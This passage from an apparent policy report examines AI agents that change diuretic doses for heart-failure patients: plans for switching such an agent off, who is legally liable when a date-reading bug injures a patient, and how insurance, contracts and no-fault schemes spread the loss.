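The option that takes the least staff time is to reduce the agent's authority in steps. The clinic first stops enrolling new patients, then returns dose changes to case-by-case approval, and switches the agent off only if that isn't enough. At 200 changes a week, about 57 proposals arrive in the first 48 hours. Reviewing them takes about three hours at three minutes each, or about 17 hours if a nurse also phones each patient for 15 minutes, compared with 210 hours for a full shutdown. Liu and Liu propose this kind of downgrading, and Utah has written it into its rules for the new pilots, but neither is evidence that it works. It fails if reviewers can't see the fault, or if the agent has stopped proposing changes that patients need.

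A last safe dose protects patients when the agent becomes unavailable. Each order would include a dose to return to and the date to do so, such as "80 mg until Monday, then 40 mg unless the clinic calls you". The clinic would keep a copy outside the agent's software, and the patient would keep one at home. The closest evidence comes from insulin pumps, which return to a preset rate when sensor readings stop. But a pump user's background dose stays roughly suitable for days, while a heart failure patient's needs can change within a week. The last safe dose therefore needs an expiry date, after which a clinician has to check it. A few patients will have no safe fixed dose, and the clinic should list them as the first to call.

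A second supplier helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weak points. Two diuretic agents that run on the same general model would both stop if the developer suspended it, much as one CrowdStrike update disabled computers at hundreds of hospitals in 2024. The clinic could run a second agent, built on a different model, in shadow mode. After a year and 10,400 decisions with no harmful errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 0.03%, far lower than the bound a replacement could reach in 60 days. The clinic would pay for two agents but use only one. The argument for this design is based on reasoning about shared failures, since the CrowdStrike study didn't compare hospitals with and without a second supplier.

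Rehearsed manual operation has somewhat more evidence behind it. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its main system for about 90 minutes and gave staff an emergency prescribing program instead. Staff issued 22 prescriptions, which took an average of about 19 minutes from issue to completion. The hospital had scheduled the shutdown for 2 a.m. and warned every department, so the case shows that a prepared switch can work under easy conditions. In *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) considered most hospitals inadequately prepared.

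ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* recommends regular training and exercises so that staff know the procedures before they need them. This is expert advice rather than a finding about patients. The diuretic clinic could usefully switch the agent off for 500 patients on a normal working day and measure how long staff take to find every current dose and pending test. The exercise would also give the clinic its own estimate of *s*, the harm from stopping, which a regulator would otherwise have to guess.

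A plan needs staff in reserve to carry it out. McGlave and colleagues cite an analysis of nursing strikes that found a large increase in deaths and readmissions, which supports having enough nurses but doesn't show how many a clinic should keep in reserve. Reserve nurses would need to adjust doses regularly to keep the skill. Keeping 18 clinicians available for a shutdown that may never happen would use up much of the money the agent saves.

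Ten clinics of this size could share the cost of one reserve of 18 clinicians if their shutdowns happened at different times. But if all ten use the same agent and the developer withdraws its model, they will need 180 clinicians on the same weekend.

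## Who is legally liable when a patient is harmed

Suppose the diuretic agent is allowed to raise a dose only if a potassium result from the past three days is normal. On Monday it finds a normal result and raises a patient's furosemide from 40 to 80 mg. The blood sample is eleven days old, but the product company's software read the date the record system copied the file instead of the date a nurse took the blood. The chart also contains a result from Friday that shows low potassium. On Thursday the patient collapses with a dangerous heart rhythm. She survives with brain damage and needs care for the rest of her life.

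In the United States she could bring claims against four parties. State law governs most of them, so the details vary.

| Defendant | Usual claim | What she must prove | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | Malpractice | A competent cardiologist would not have approved this order, or would not have delegated dose changes on these terms | Expert witness; record of what he opened; the limits he set |
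| Clinic | Vicarious liability, or its own negligence | An employee was negligent at work, or the clinic chose, installed or monitored the agent carelessly | Employment contract; safety case; alarm logs; earlier incidents |
| Product company | Product liability, or negligence | The agent was defective | Code and logs; complaints from other clinics; a safer design |
| Model developer | Product liability for a component, or negligence | The model itself was defective, or the developer helped to build it into the agent in an unsafe way | Model version; repeat tests on the same chart; messages between the two companies |

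In every row she must also prove causation, usually to the standard of "more likely than not". This is difficult because she has heart failure and her potassium was already low, so she might have collapsed on the old dose too. If the higher dose only adds cases, the chance that it caused hers is:

(risk on the new dose − risk on the old dose) ÷ risk on the new dose

A patient must show that the agent more likely than not caused her harm. If the agent raised her risk that week from 1% to 3%, the chance that it caused the harm is 67% and she can win. If it raised her risk from 1% to 1.8%, the chance is 44% and she loses, although her risk nearly doubled. Some states soften this rule by compensating patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

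### The cardiologist and the clinic

To win a malpractice claim, the patient must show that the cardiologist owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent colleague and injured her as a result. At A2, he approved the order. If the screen displayed "potassium normal, Saturday", he will argue that any competent cardiologist would have believed it. Her expert will answer that he could have opened Friday's result with one click.

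At A3 the cardiologist never saw the order, so the dispute is about his earlier decisions: whether he set sensible limits, enrolled a suitable patient and responded to warnings about the agent. Courts usually judge such decisions by what the profession does, but cardiologists have no established custom for delegating dose changes to software, so both sides could probably find a credible expert to support them.

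Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer was careful. This helps the patient if the cardiologist is a negligent employee. The agent is not a legal person, so it can't be an employee. If every human acted reasonably and only the software went wrong, the clinic owes her nothing under the ordinary rule. A court could extend the rule to software by analogy, but that would be a new step.

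She can also argue that the clinic itself was negligent. The invented safety case warned that a faulty record connection could make several checks fail together. If the clinic read that warning and never installed an alarm, she can use the clinic's own safety case as evidence against it.

### The product company and the model developer

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the doctor's conduct. The patient could argue that the agent's design was defective because the company could have made it safer, at very little cost, by having it read the date of the blood sample. She could also argue that the company failed to warn the clinic. Many states' tests for defective design and warnings come close to a test of whether the company was careless, even though people often call product liability "strict".

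A patient who brings a product liability claim must first persuade the court that the agent is a product. American law traditionally defined a product as a physical thing, which covers software inside an insulin pump more easily than an agent on a remote server. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida let product claims over a companion chatbot proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies later settled. If the court treats the agent as a service, the patient must prove negligence. Courts also generally treat hospitals and clinics as service providers, so she can't easily bring a strict product liability claim against her clinic.

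The model developer is the hardest defendant to hold liable. A company that supplies a sound component isn't normally liable because someone else built it into an unsafe product. Here the fault is in the product company's code, so the developer probably wouldn't be liable. The case against it would be stronger if the model had received both dates and ignored the newer result, but the developer could still argue that it sold a general model and that the product company should have tested it on charts.

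The learned-intermediary rule is another possible defence for the product company. A manufacturer of a prescription drug or device normally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then advises the patient. The rule makes sense at A1 or A2. At A3 no doctor considers the individual dose change, so there may be no intermediary. Courts have made exceptions for mass vaccination programmes in which no doctor assessed each person, and a patient could argue that an agent at A3 is similar. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the manufacturer of a surgical robot also had to warn the hospital that bought it. The learned-intermediary rule covers only warnings, so it would not defeat her claim about the date error.

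### When federal approval blocks a claim

A claim against a medical device manufacturer can also fail because of federal pre-emption, under which federal law overrides state law. A 1976 statute stops states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and a successful injury claim can count as such a requirement.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that had reached the market without an in-depth FDA safety review because it was substantially equivalent to an older device. The Court noted that equivalence reviews took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for full premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that federal law barred claims over a catheter that had burst in a patient's artery, because the device had full premarket approval. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer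 broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty.

| Legal status of the diuretic agent | Likely effect on her claim against the product company |
|---|---|
| Not a medical device | The device statute does not block it |
| Cleared as equivalent to an older device | *Lohr* leaves most claims open |
| Authorised as a new type of device with special controls | Unsettled |
| Full premarket approval | *Riegel* blocks most claims unless the company broke a federal requirement |

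An agent with no close predecessor might fall in the third row. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a federal trial court in Louisiana held that the special controls for a glucose monitor pre-empted a patient's claims, but one trial court's ruling doesn't settle the question nationally.

The most demanding approval therefore gives the manufacturer the most protection from lawsuits by injured patients. One defence is that jurors see the person a device injured but not those it helped, while the FDA weighs both. This argument is more persuasive for a catheter that stays the same after approval than for an agent whose model changes every few months. Pre-emption doesn't protect the cardiologist or the clinic, so a patient who can't sue the manufacturer has more reason to sue them.

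### Cases so far

Few court cases about clinical software involve AI, and hardly any involve agents. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) identified 51 court decisions about physical injuries involving software, most of it conventional.

The oldest well-known example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software faults contributed to massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The patients and families who sued settled out of court, so their cases set little precedent. *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022) is closer to the diuretic case, since both concern how software handled the time or date of a clinical instruction. A patient suffered brain damage after gallbladder surgery when staff did not monitor his oxygen as the surgeon intended, and the lawsuit blamed the way Cerner's software scheduled the order. A federal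 appeals court revived the claim after a lower court had dismissed it.

The large settlements over clinical software have mostly involved governments rather than injured patients. In 2017 the electronic health records company eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented what its software could do. Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in 2020, after taking money from an opioid manufacturer to design alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. In 2024 Pieces Technologies reached a settlement, with no fine, with the Texas attorney general over its accuracy claims for generative AI that summarises patients' charts. None of these settlements established who pays when software changes a dose and injures someone.

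Few agents control treatment, most disputes settle privately, and a patient who doesn't know that software chose her dose has no reason to sue its manufacturer. The shortage of cases therefore doesn't show that agents rarely injure people.

### The European Union's new product law

If the patient lived in the European Union, the software question would be much simpler because the revised Product Liability Directive (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or a remote server. A manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defect even if it was careful, and it can't exclude this liability by contract. The supplier of a defective component, possibly the model developer, may be liable alongside the manufacturer. The directive does not make the cardiologist or clinic liable just for using the product.

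The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier in three ways:

- Disclosure. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- Presumption of defect. The court presumes that the agent was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
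- Presumption of causation. The court presumes causation if the agent was defective and the injury is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. In this case it might show that her potassium was low enough on Friday to cause the heart rhythm without any dose change.

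A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from an update under the manufacturer's control. It may have a defence if the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence wouldn't cover the date error, which an ordinary test would have found, but it might cover unexpected behaviour by a new model.

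The new directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. Lawyers dispute whether the 1985 directive applies to software. Member states must write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

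The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claim that the clinic ignored an alarm therefore still depends on each country's rules.

### Utah's terms

In Utah's pilots, every prescription goes out under the licence of a named physician, the "prescriber of record", and patients keep all their usual malpractice remedies, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office also says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their user terms. According to its summary of the Legion Health agreement, the state waives some licensing enforcement but does not waive any patient's legal remedies.

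Doctronic's signed October 2025 agreement supports only part of this. It preserves an injured patient's right to seek any available remedy from the company, but it doesn't ban disclaimers. The office's list of later contract changes doesn't include a ban either, though the office may have imposed one separately under its power to prescribe further safeguards.

Under the agreement, the state won't enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A patient can still sue this physician, but the state has given up much of its power to discipline him for that role, even though the office says that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". The no-contact condition also discourages physicians from contacting patients, because one who phones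 a patient to ask about her potassium may lose his protection from those rules.

Mello criticised the pilot in March 2026 for leaving accountability unclear, partly because Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for the system, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). By November, Doctronic's *Terms of Service* exempted Utah renewals from the disclaimers that cover the company's free chatbot. They also defined each renewal as the practice of medicine by the named physician, even if he never reviewed it.

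The November terms still limit what a patient can recover. As far as the law allows, they exclude indirect and punitive damages and cap the company's liability at the limits of its insurance. Most disputes go to private arbitration unless the patient opts out within 30 days. Arbitration produces few public rulings, so the law might remain unclear even after a serious injury.

Mello's broader criticism therefore still holds. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), she said it was unclear whether the company has the same responsibility as the doctor who signs. She said courts have not decided, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, also considers the liability rules unsettled. Doctronic must list any legal action in its final report to the state,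 and that list could provide some of the missing evidence.

### Are clinicians "liability sinks"?

The main objection to relying on a named clinician is that the clinician may become a "liability sink", absorbing liability for software as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (Tom Lawton and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual arrangement, in which AI recommends and a clinician decides, can reduce the clinician to a "sense check". The clinician remains legally accountable but may not understand how the software reached its recommendation or have practical control over it.

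LaRocco and colleagues extend the argument to prescribing agents and argue that the institutions that control design and deployment should be liable, which broadly matches their survey respondents' answers. They suggest that the clinician should usually be liable for a choice between several defensible treatments, while the developer should be liable when the agent failed to recognise an unfamiliar case. This division is reasonable for cases that the agent escalates, but it doesn't resolve the potassium case, in which the agent was confident and the error came from a date.

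The best argument for holding a named clinician liable is that it protects patients. The clinician is easy to identify, licensed and usually insured, and courts know how to judge a clinician's conduct. A patient can sue without first working out which of several companies caused the error. A clinician who could be sued also has a reason to refuse to use a bad agent. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's licensing board to preserve physician oversight, though oversight requires more than a physician's name on a prescription.

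The reply is convincing only if the clinician can refuse the agent or check its work. An employed cardiologist with 36 seconds per order can do neither very well. Naming the clinician as responsible doesn't guarantee that the patient will be compensated either. Doctronic's terms establish that the physician owes the patient a duty, but under ordinary malpractice law the patient must still prove that the physician breached it. If the physician approved a sensible protocol and the software misread a date, the patient may lose and receive nothing, even though the lawsuit could damage the physician's reputation.

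### Which rule reaches the party that could prevent the error?

Two proposals would move the cost of injuries away from individual clinicians. Under enterprise liability, the organisation that provides the care pays for negligent injuries, or in stronger versions for all injuries from the agent's errors. The patient does not have to identify who made the mistake. In 1994, Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler argued for a version covering hospitals. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for injuries from a defect even if it took reasonable care. In 2014, David Vladeck proposed strict liability for driverless cars, with the option of treating the companies involved as a common enterprise.

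An economic test for comparing these rules is whether they charge the party that can prevent the injury most cheaply. Suppose 100 clinics use the diuretic agent, and the date error injures five patients a year at a cost of $1 million each. Any of three measures would prevent all five injuries:

| Party | Measure | Yearly cost across all clinics | Cheaper than paying $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
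| Product company | Read and test the sample date | $50,000 | Yes |
| Clinics | Check the record connection every day | $2 million | Yes |
| Cardiologists | Open the laboratory result before every dose change | $10.4 million | No |

The assumptions behind the last figure are 200 changes a week at each clinic, three minutes per change and $200 an hour. If the cardiologists are liable, paying for the injuries costs them less than preventing them. Making the clinics liable would produce a useful check, but at 40 times the cost of fixing the software. Strict liability for the product company gives the best result here.

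Other causes lead to different answers. If the clinic ignored an alarm about its record connection for a week, the clinic could have prevented the injury at the lowest cost. If the cardiologist enrolled a patient whose kidneys made the agent's dose range unsafe, the cardiologist could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If the model developer caused the injury by changing the model without notice, the developer should ultimately bear the cost.

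No single rule makes the right party pay in every case, but the patient shouldn't have to find the cause before anyone pays for her care. The clinic could pay her first and then recover the money from whichever party caused the error. This suits an agent better than relying on the named physician, because the clinic can obtain logs and compare incidents more easily than the patient can. But a clinic that failed to recover the money would pay for injuries it could not have prevented, and that might discourage small clinics from using an agent even where patients have no cardiologist. If the product company's contract excludes the clinic's claim, the company also has much less reason to spend the $50,000 that would have fixed the date error.

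## How insurance and contracts spread the loss

Even if a court rules that a company owes an injured patient money, the company may be unable to pay. How much the patient receives depends on which insurance policies apply, what the companies promised one another in their contracts, and how much each can afford.

### One claim, from judgment to payment

Suppose, using invented figures, that the patient with low potassium wins $6 million, most of it for lifelong care. The court holds the clinic responsible for $2 million because it never installed the alarm, and the product company for $4 million because of the date error. Each owes only its own share, although some states would let her collect the whole sum from either.

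The clinic pays its $100,000 deductible. Its malpractice insurer pays the next $1 million, which is the policy's limit, so the clinic must pay another $900,000 itself. The product company's insurer pays $2 million, and the company pays its last $750,000 and closes.

| Who pays | Company's policy covers AI | Company's policy excludes AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic (deductible and own funds) | $1 million | $1 million |
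| Clinic's malpractice insurer | $1 million | $1 million |
| Product company | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |
| Product company's insurer | $2 million | Nothing |
| Model developer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unpaid, so the patient bears it | $1.25 million | $3.25 million |

The clinic's contract may include an indemnity, a promise by the product company to reimburse the clinic for such claims, but a bankrupt company can't keep that promise. Both insurers may recover part of their payments from reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, but this doesn't increase the patient's award. Reinsurance matters more when insurers decide what to cover, because an insurer whose reinsurer refuses AI risks will probably refuse them too.

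Timing can also leave the claim uninsured. Malpractice and technology policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the injury happened. If the product company closes and stops paying premiums before the patient sues, no policy may apply unless the company bought extra "tail" cover. A 12-month pilot could easily end before its patients make their claims.

### What model developers and software vendors promise

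OpenAI's published contracts show how a model developer limits what it might owe. In the November 2024 version of its Healthcare Addendum, OpenAI requires customers to ensure that only suitably licensed or qualified people use its output for healthcare. It disclaims responsibility for any diagnosis or course of treatment and states that its services are "not intended to be used in a manner that constitutes a medical device". The addendum caps OpenAI's liability at the greater of $1 million and three times the customer's payments over the past year.

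These terms fit an agent that advises a cardiologist, but they are hard to reconcile with an agent at A3, which acts without a clinician's review and is probably a medical device. The addendum also makes the customer responsible for matching each output to the right patient. A product company that breaks these rules loses the addendum's protection against claims for indirect losses.

Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, a company that builds an application must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to it. The agreement caps each side's liability at what the customer paid in the past 12 months, but the cap doesn't apply to indemnities or to exceptions such as gross negligence. If the diuretic company pays OpenAI $200,000 a year, it could recover at most $200,000 for an ordinary breach of the agreement, but it might owe OpenAI millions if a patient sued OpenAI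 over the agent.

OpenAI's own indemnity in that agreement covers claims that its services infringe intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service Terms* extend this protection to output for enterprise customers, including those using ChatGPT for Healthcare. A hospital would therefore be protected if the output copied a textbook, but not if it gave the wrong dose. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer may leave on 30 days' notice, but leaving doesn't compensate anyone the update has already injured.

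Large customers may negotiate better terms, and published terms change. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such changes, records that OpenAI revised its customer indemnity wording on 26 May 2026.

It makes sense for the product company to carry most of the risk, except when the developer causes the injury by changing the model. Contracts between the two companies don't stop the patient from suing the developer, because she hasn't signed them, but they determine whether the developer can recover the damages from the product company, which is much smaller.

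Vendors of hospital software have long used similar terms. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described how "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for health record systems left clinicians and hospitals liable even for software faults the vendor knew about.

### Insurance for clinical agents in 2026

A product company may have several policies and still have no cover for a wrong dose. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance pays for losses from faulty software but often excludes bodily injury. General liability insurance covers bodily injury but often excludes professional services. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) argues that existing policies may cover many AI losses. Insurers call cover "silent" when the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI.

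New exclusions are making silent cover less dependable. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover.
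- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, so it wouldn't affect a claim over a wrong dose.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses". That clearly includes a language-model agent. But the potassium injury came from ordinary code that read the wrong date. The insurer would say the injury still arose out of generative AI, because the agent wrote the order. The company would reply that the same bug would have misled any program, and courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly. The outcome is uncertain, and the patient could wait years for it.

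It is also unclear how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know. He argued that without exclusions, insurers might refuse some customers altogether. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them. Berkley, an insurer, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers', errors-and-omissions and fiduciary policies, which rules out claims arising from almost any use or development of AI.

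Verisk's forms change general liability policies, so they don't remove a cardiologist's malpractice cover. But at A3 his insurer could argue that he didn't provide the service that injured the patient, because he never approved the order. Malpractice insurers don't seem to agree on this, so a clinic should get its insurer's position in writing before it stops approving individual doses.

Insurers also have little claims history on which to base prices. A Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. About 10% were "personal injury" cases, but in the study that term refers to harms such as privacy violations and misuse of personal data, so the figure is little help in estimating how often software physically injures patients.

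Some specialist policies cover AI explicitly. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported on one that Armilla had developed with insurers at Lloyd's of London. It could pay if a tool's accuracy fell from, say, 95% to 85%, but not merely because the tool made a mistake. This might help after a bad update, but it wouldn't help a patient harmed by an agent that doses diuretics as well as expected and still gets one dose in a thousand dangerously wrong.

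### Doctronic's policy and Utah's rule

Fortune (2026) reports, citing the company, that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the policy holds the system to the same standard of accountability as a physician. Neither article names the insurer or states the policy's limits. The limits matter more than usual because Doctronic's terms of service cap its liability at those limits. A patient therefore can't tell from these articles whether $1 million or $50 million would be available.

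The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires companies in its pilots to insure or self-insure against AI clinical risks before they enrol a patient. An insurance policy must explicitly cover risks that the AI initiates, which should prevent disputes over whether a policy that doesn't mention AI covers them. But a company that self-insures pays from its own funds, and the office's public rule sets no minimum for those funds or for the amount a policy must cover.

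Doctronic's signed October 2025 agreement requires the company to have adequate "financial resources" but does not specify an insurance policy or an amount. It also requires Doctronic to protect the state office and the licensing division from claims arising from the pilot, so after a serious failure the state could compete with patients for the company's money. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists changes to the pilot's terms "to clarify liability" but gives no insurance limits.

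Utah does set a minimum for online contract pharmacies, which need public liability cover of at least $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total under the Utah Administrative Code's *Qualifications for Licensure*. A regulator could set a similar minimum for clinical agents, although $3 million would be far too little if one fault injured a thousand people.

### When one update injures a thousand people

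Suppose an agent manages 100,000 patients and causes ten unrelated injuries a year, each costing $500,000. The average loss is $5 million a year, or $50 per patient. A second agent causes no such injuries, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update injures 1,000 people, at the same cost per injury. The average loss is again $5 million a year, but a year with a faulty update brings a loss of $500 million.

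With unrelated injuries, the yearly total stays near the average. If they follow the usual pattern for rare, independent events (a Poisson distribution), there will be no more than 18 in about 99% of years, costing at most $9 million. The second insurer needs $500 million available every year. It can't rely on reserves, because insurers set those aside for injuries that have already happened. It needs capital, and investors expect a return for putting capital at risk. Assume that they want 8% a year:

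| | Ten unrelated injuries a year | 1% chance of 1,000 injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $5 million | $5 million |
| Loss the insurer prepares for | $9 million | $500 million |
| Capital needed above the average loss | $4 million | $495 million |
| Premium, including the cost of capital | $5.3 million | $44.6 million |
| Premium per patient | $53 | $446 |

A large insurer could charge much less than $446 because the same capital can support several unrelated risks. With ten such agents, the chance of two or more bad updates in one year is 0.4%. If the insurer accepts that chance and holds $500 million in capital to cover all ten, the premium falls to about $86 per patient. But the lower premium is adequate only if the agents fail independently. If all ten run on the same general model, one update could injure 10,000 people and cost $5 billion.

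An Aon executive similarly told the Financial Times in November 2025 that he thought the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company that used an AI agent, but not thousands of separate losses caused by one developer's mistake. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, in the newsletter insuranceintel, lists correlated failures among the main obstacles to insuring AI, along with unclear responsibility among vendors and missing logs. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage gives some idea of how much might go uninsured. Parametrix, a firm that insures against outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of that.

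Even $50 per patient is a lot for a cheap service. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal when the pilot began, according to Becker's, so a patient who renews one drug every 90 days would pay $16 a year. Renewals should cause fewer injuries than dose changes, so $50 is not an estimate of Doctronic's risk. But such low fees leave little money to pay for rare disasters.

A small company also has a weak incentive to prevent a disaster it can't pay for. If it has $10 million and no insurance, a $500 million loss would bankrupt it but cost it only $10 million. A 1% annual chance of that loss therefore costs the company $100,000 a year on average, while the injuries cost patients and everyone else far more. The company would save money by skipping tests that cost $1 million a year, even if they would prevent the bad update entirely. It would also have about a 90% chance of going ten years without such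 a loss, so the decision would probably look sensible.

### Minimum cover and pooled funds

Mandatory insurance would guarantee the patient some money, but the amount depends on the policy's wording as well as its limit. Suppose a faulty update injures 1,000 patients, and the agent's company has the cover Utah requires of online pharmacies, which is $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total. If the update counts as one occurrence, the insurer pays $1 million, or $1,000 per patient. If each injury is a separate occurrence, the insurer pays the full $3 million, or $3,000 per patient.

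*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would require a company to have malpractice insurance and a bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the company doesn't. But if the regulator misses its deadline, a company that swears it has met the insurance and other requirements would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days, possibly before the regulator has seen its insurance policy.

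The Cicero Institute's bill would also limit non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, against companies in its supervised trial period. The Institute says this would encourage companies to enter the market, which may be true, but it would leave patients who use the least proven products, and so take the greatest risk, with the weakest claims.

Pooled funds spread large losses among more payers. Indiana's malpractice fund, which healthcare providers finance through a surcharge, pays the part of an award between $500,000 and the overall cap of $1.8 million. This protects patients better than one small policy does, though the cap would cut the $6 million award to less than a third. A new fund would also be too small to cover an early disaster. If it collected $5 million a year and the faulty update came after five years, it would have $25 million, or 5% of the loss.

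The fund could instead charge its members after a disaster. US nuclear operators do this. Each reactor site has about $500 million of ordinary insurance, and every operator is charged if an accident costs more. This suits accidents that happen at one site, but if all the fund's members use the same faulty model, each will have its own injured patients when it is charged for the other members' losses.

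### No-fault compensation

A no-fault scheme pays for an injury without deciding who was careless. New Zealand has run one since 1974, and patients there generally can't sue for ordinary damages. The scheme pays for treatment and rehabilitation, replaces 80% of lost earnings, and may pay a lump sum for permanent impairment.

New Zealand's no-fault compensation scheme is faster and cheaper than litigation. Marie Bismark and Ron Paterson reported in 2006 that it decided most claims within weeks and spent about 10% of its budget on administration. The same year, David Studdert and colleagues reported that closed US malpractice claims had taken an average of five years from injury to resolution, with 54 cents spent on administration for every dollar of compensation. The two cost figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap between them is large.

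Under such a scheme, the diuretic patient wouldn't have to show which company caused the date error. She would still have to show that treatment, rather than heart failure, caused her collapse. New Zealand also requires that a registered health professional gave or directed the treatment. Treatment by an agent working within a cardiologist's limits would probably qualify, but treatment by an agent with no responsible clinician might not.

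The US vaccine programme is narrower. It began in 1988, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market. It is funded by a tax on each vaccine dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The law sets a target of 240 days for a decision, but in 2014 the Government Accountability Office found that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. The $250,000 limit on compensation for pain and suffering hasn't changed since 1986.

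A similar list could work well for a diuretic agent. The fund might presume causation if a patient's potassium became dangerously low within two weeks of a dose increase the agent ordered. The fund could confirm the timing from the order log. It would pay some patients whose potassium would have fallen anyway, but it would spend less on experts.

The main objection to replacing lawsuits with a compensation fund is that companies may be less careful if nobody can sue them. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed US studies in 2020 and found that most showed no link between malpractice risk and the quality of care, so removing lawsuits might do little harm. But those studies concerned doctors and hospitals, and the threat of large damages might affect a software company more, because it can prevent the same injury at every clinic by correcting its code. A fund could preserve some of that pressure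 by charging higher levies to companies whose agents injure more patients.

### Cover that depends on audits

An insurer could also refuse to cover an agent until it passes an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, combines a standard, audits and insurance in this way. For the diuretic agent, the insurer might require a fixed model version, tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors, and a gradual release of each update. Releasing an update to 1% of patients first would cut the number exposed to a fault from 100,000 to 1,000. If the fault still injured 1% of those exposed, and the company found it before releasing the update to more patients, it would injure about ten people instead of 1,000.

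Anaesthesia offers an encouraging precedent. In the 1980s US anaesthetists adopted monitoring standards, and some malpractice insurers offered discounts to those who used devices that measure blood oxygen. Injuries and premiums later fell, but drugs, equipment and training also improved, so the discounts can't be credited with the whole improvement. Unlike an oxygen monitor, which does the same job every day, an agent can change when it is updated, so an earlier audit may no longer apply.

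Investigating claims also requires records. The Cicero Institute's bill would make companies keep each version of their software's logic for two years, except for parts they can't access, such as another developer's general model. If a malpractice case takes five years to resolve, two years may be too short. The exception could also leave out the component that caused the error.

If an insurer offering conditional cover cancels the policy as soon as an agent fails an audit, injured patients may be left without compensation just when the risk is highest. A safer plan would be to stop the agent from making new dose changes but keep paying claims from earlier ones while clinicians take over.

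### What patients still bear

The patient with the $6 million award collects $4.75 million if the product company's policy covers AI. Malpractice lawyers commonly take about a third, which leaves her with roughly $3.2 million before other expenses. If her health insurer paid her hospital bills, it can often reclaim that money from the award. She may also have to pay for her care during the years before the case ends.

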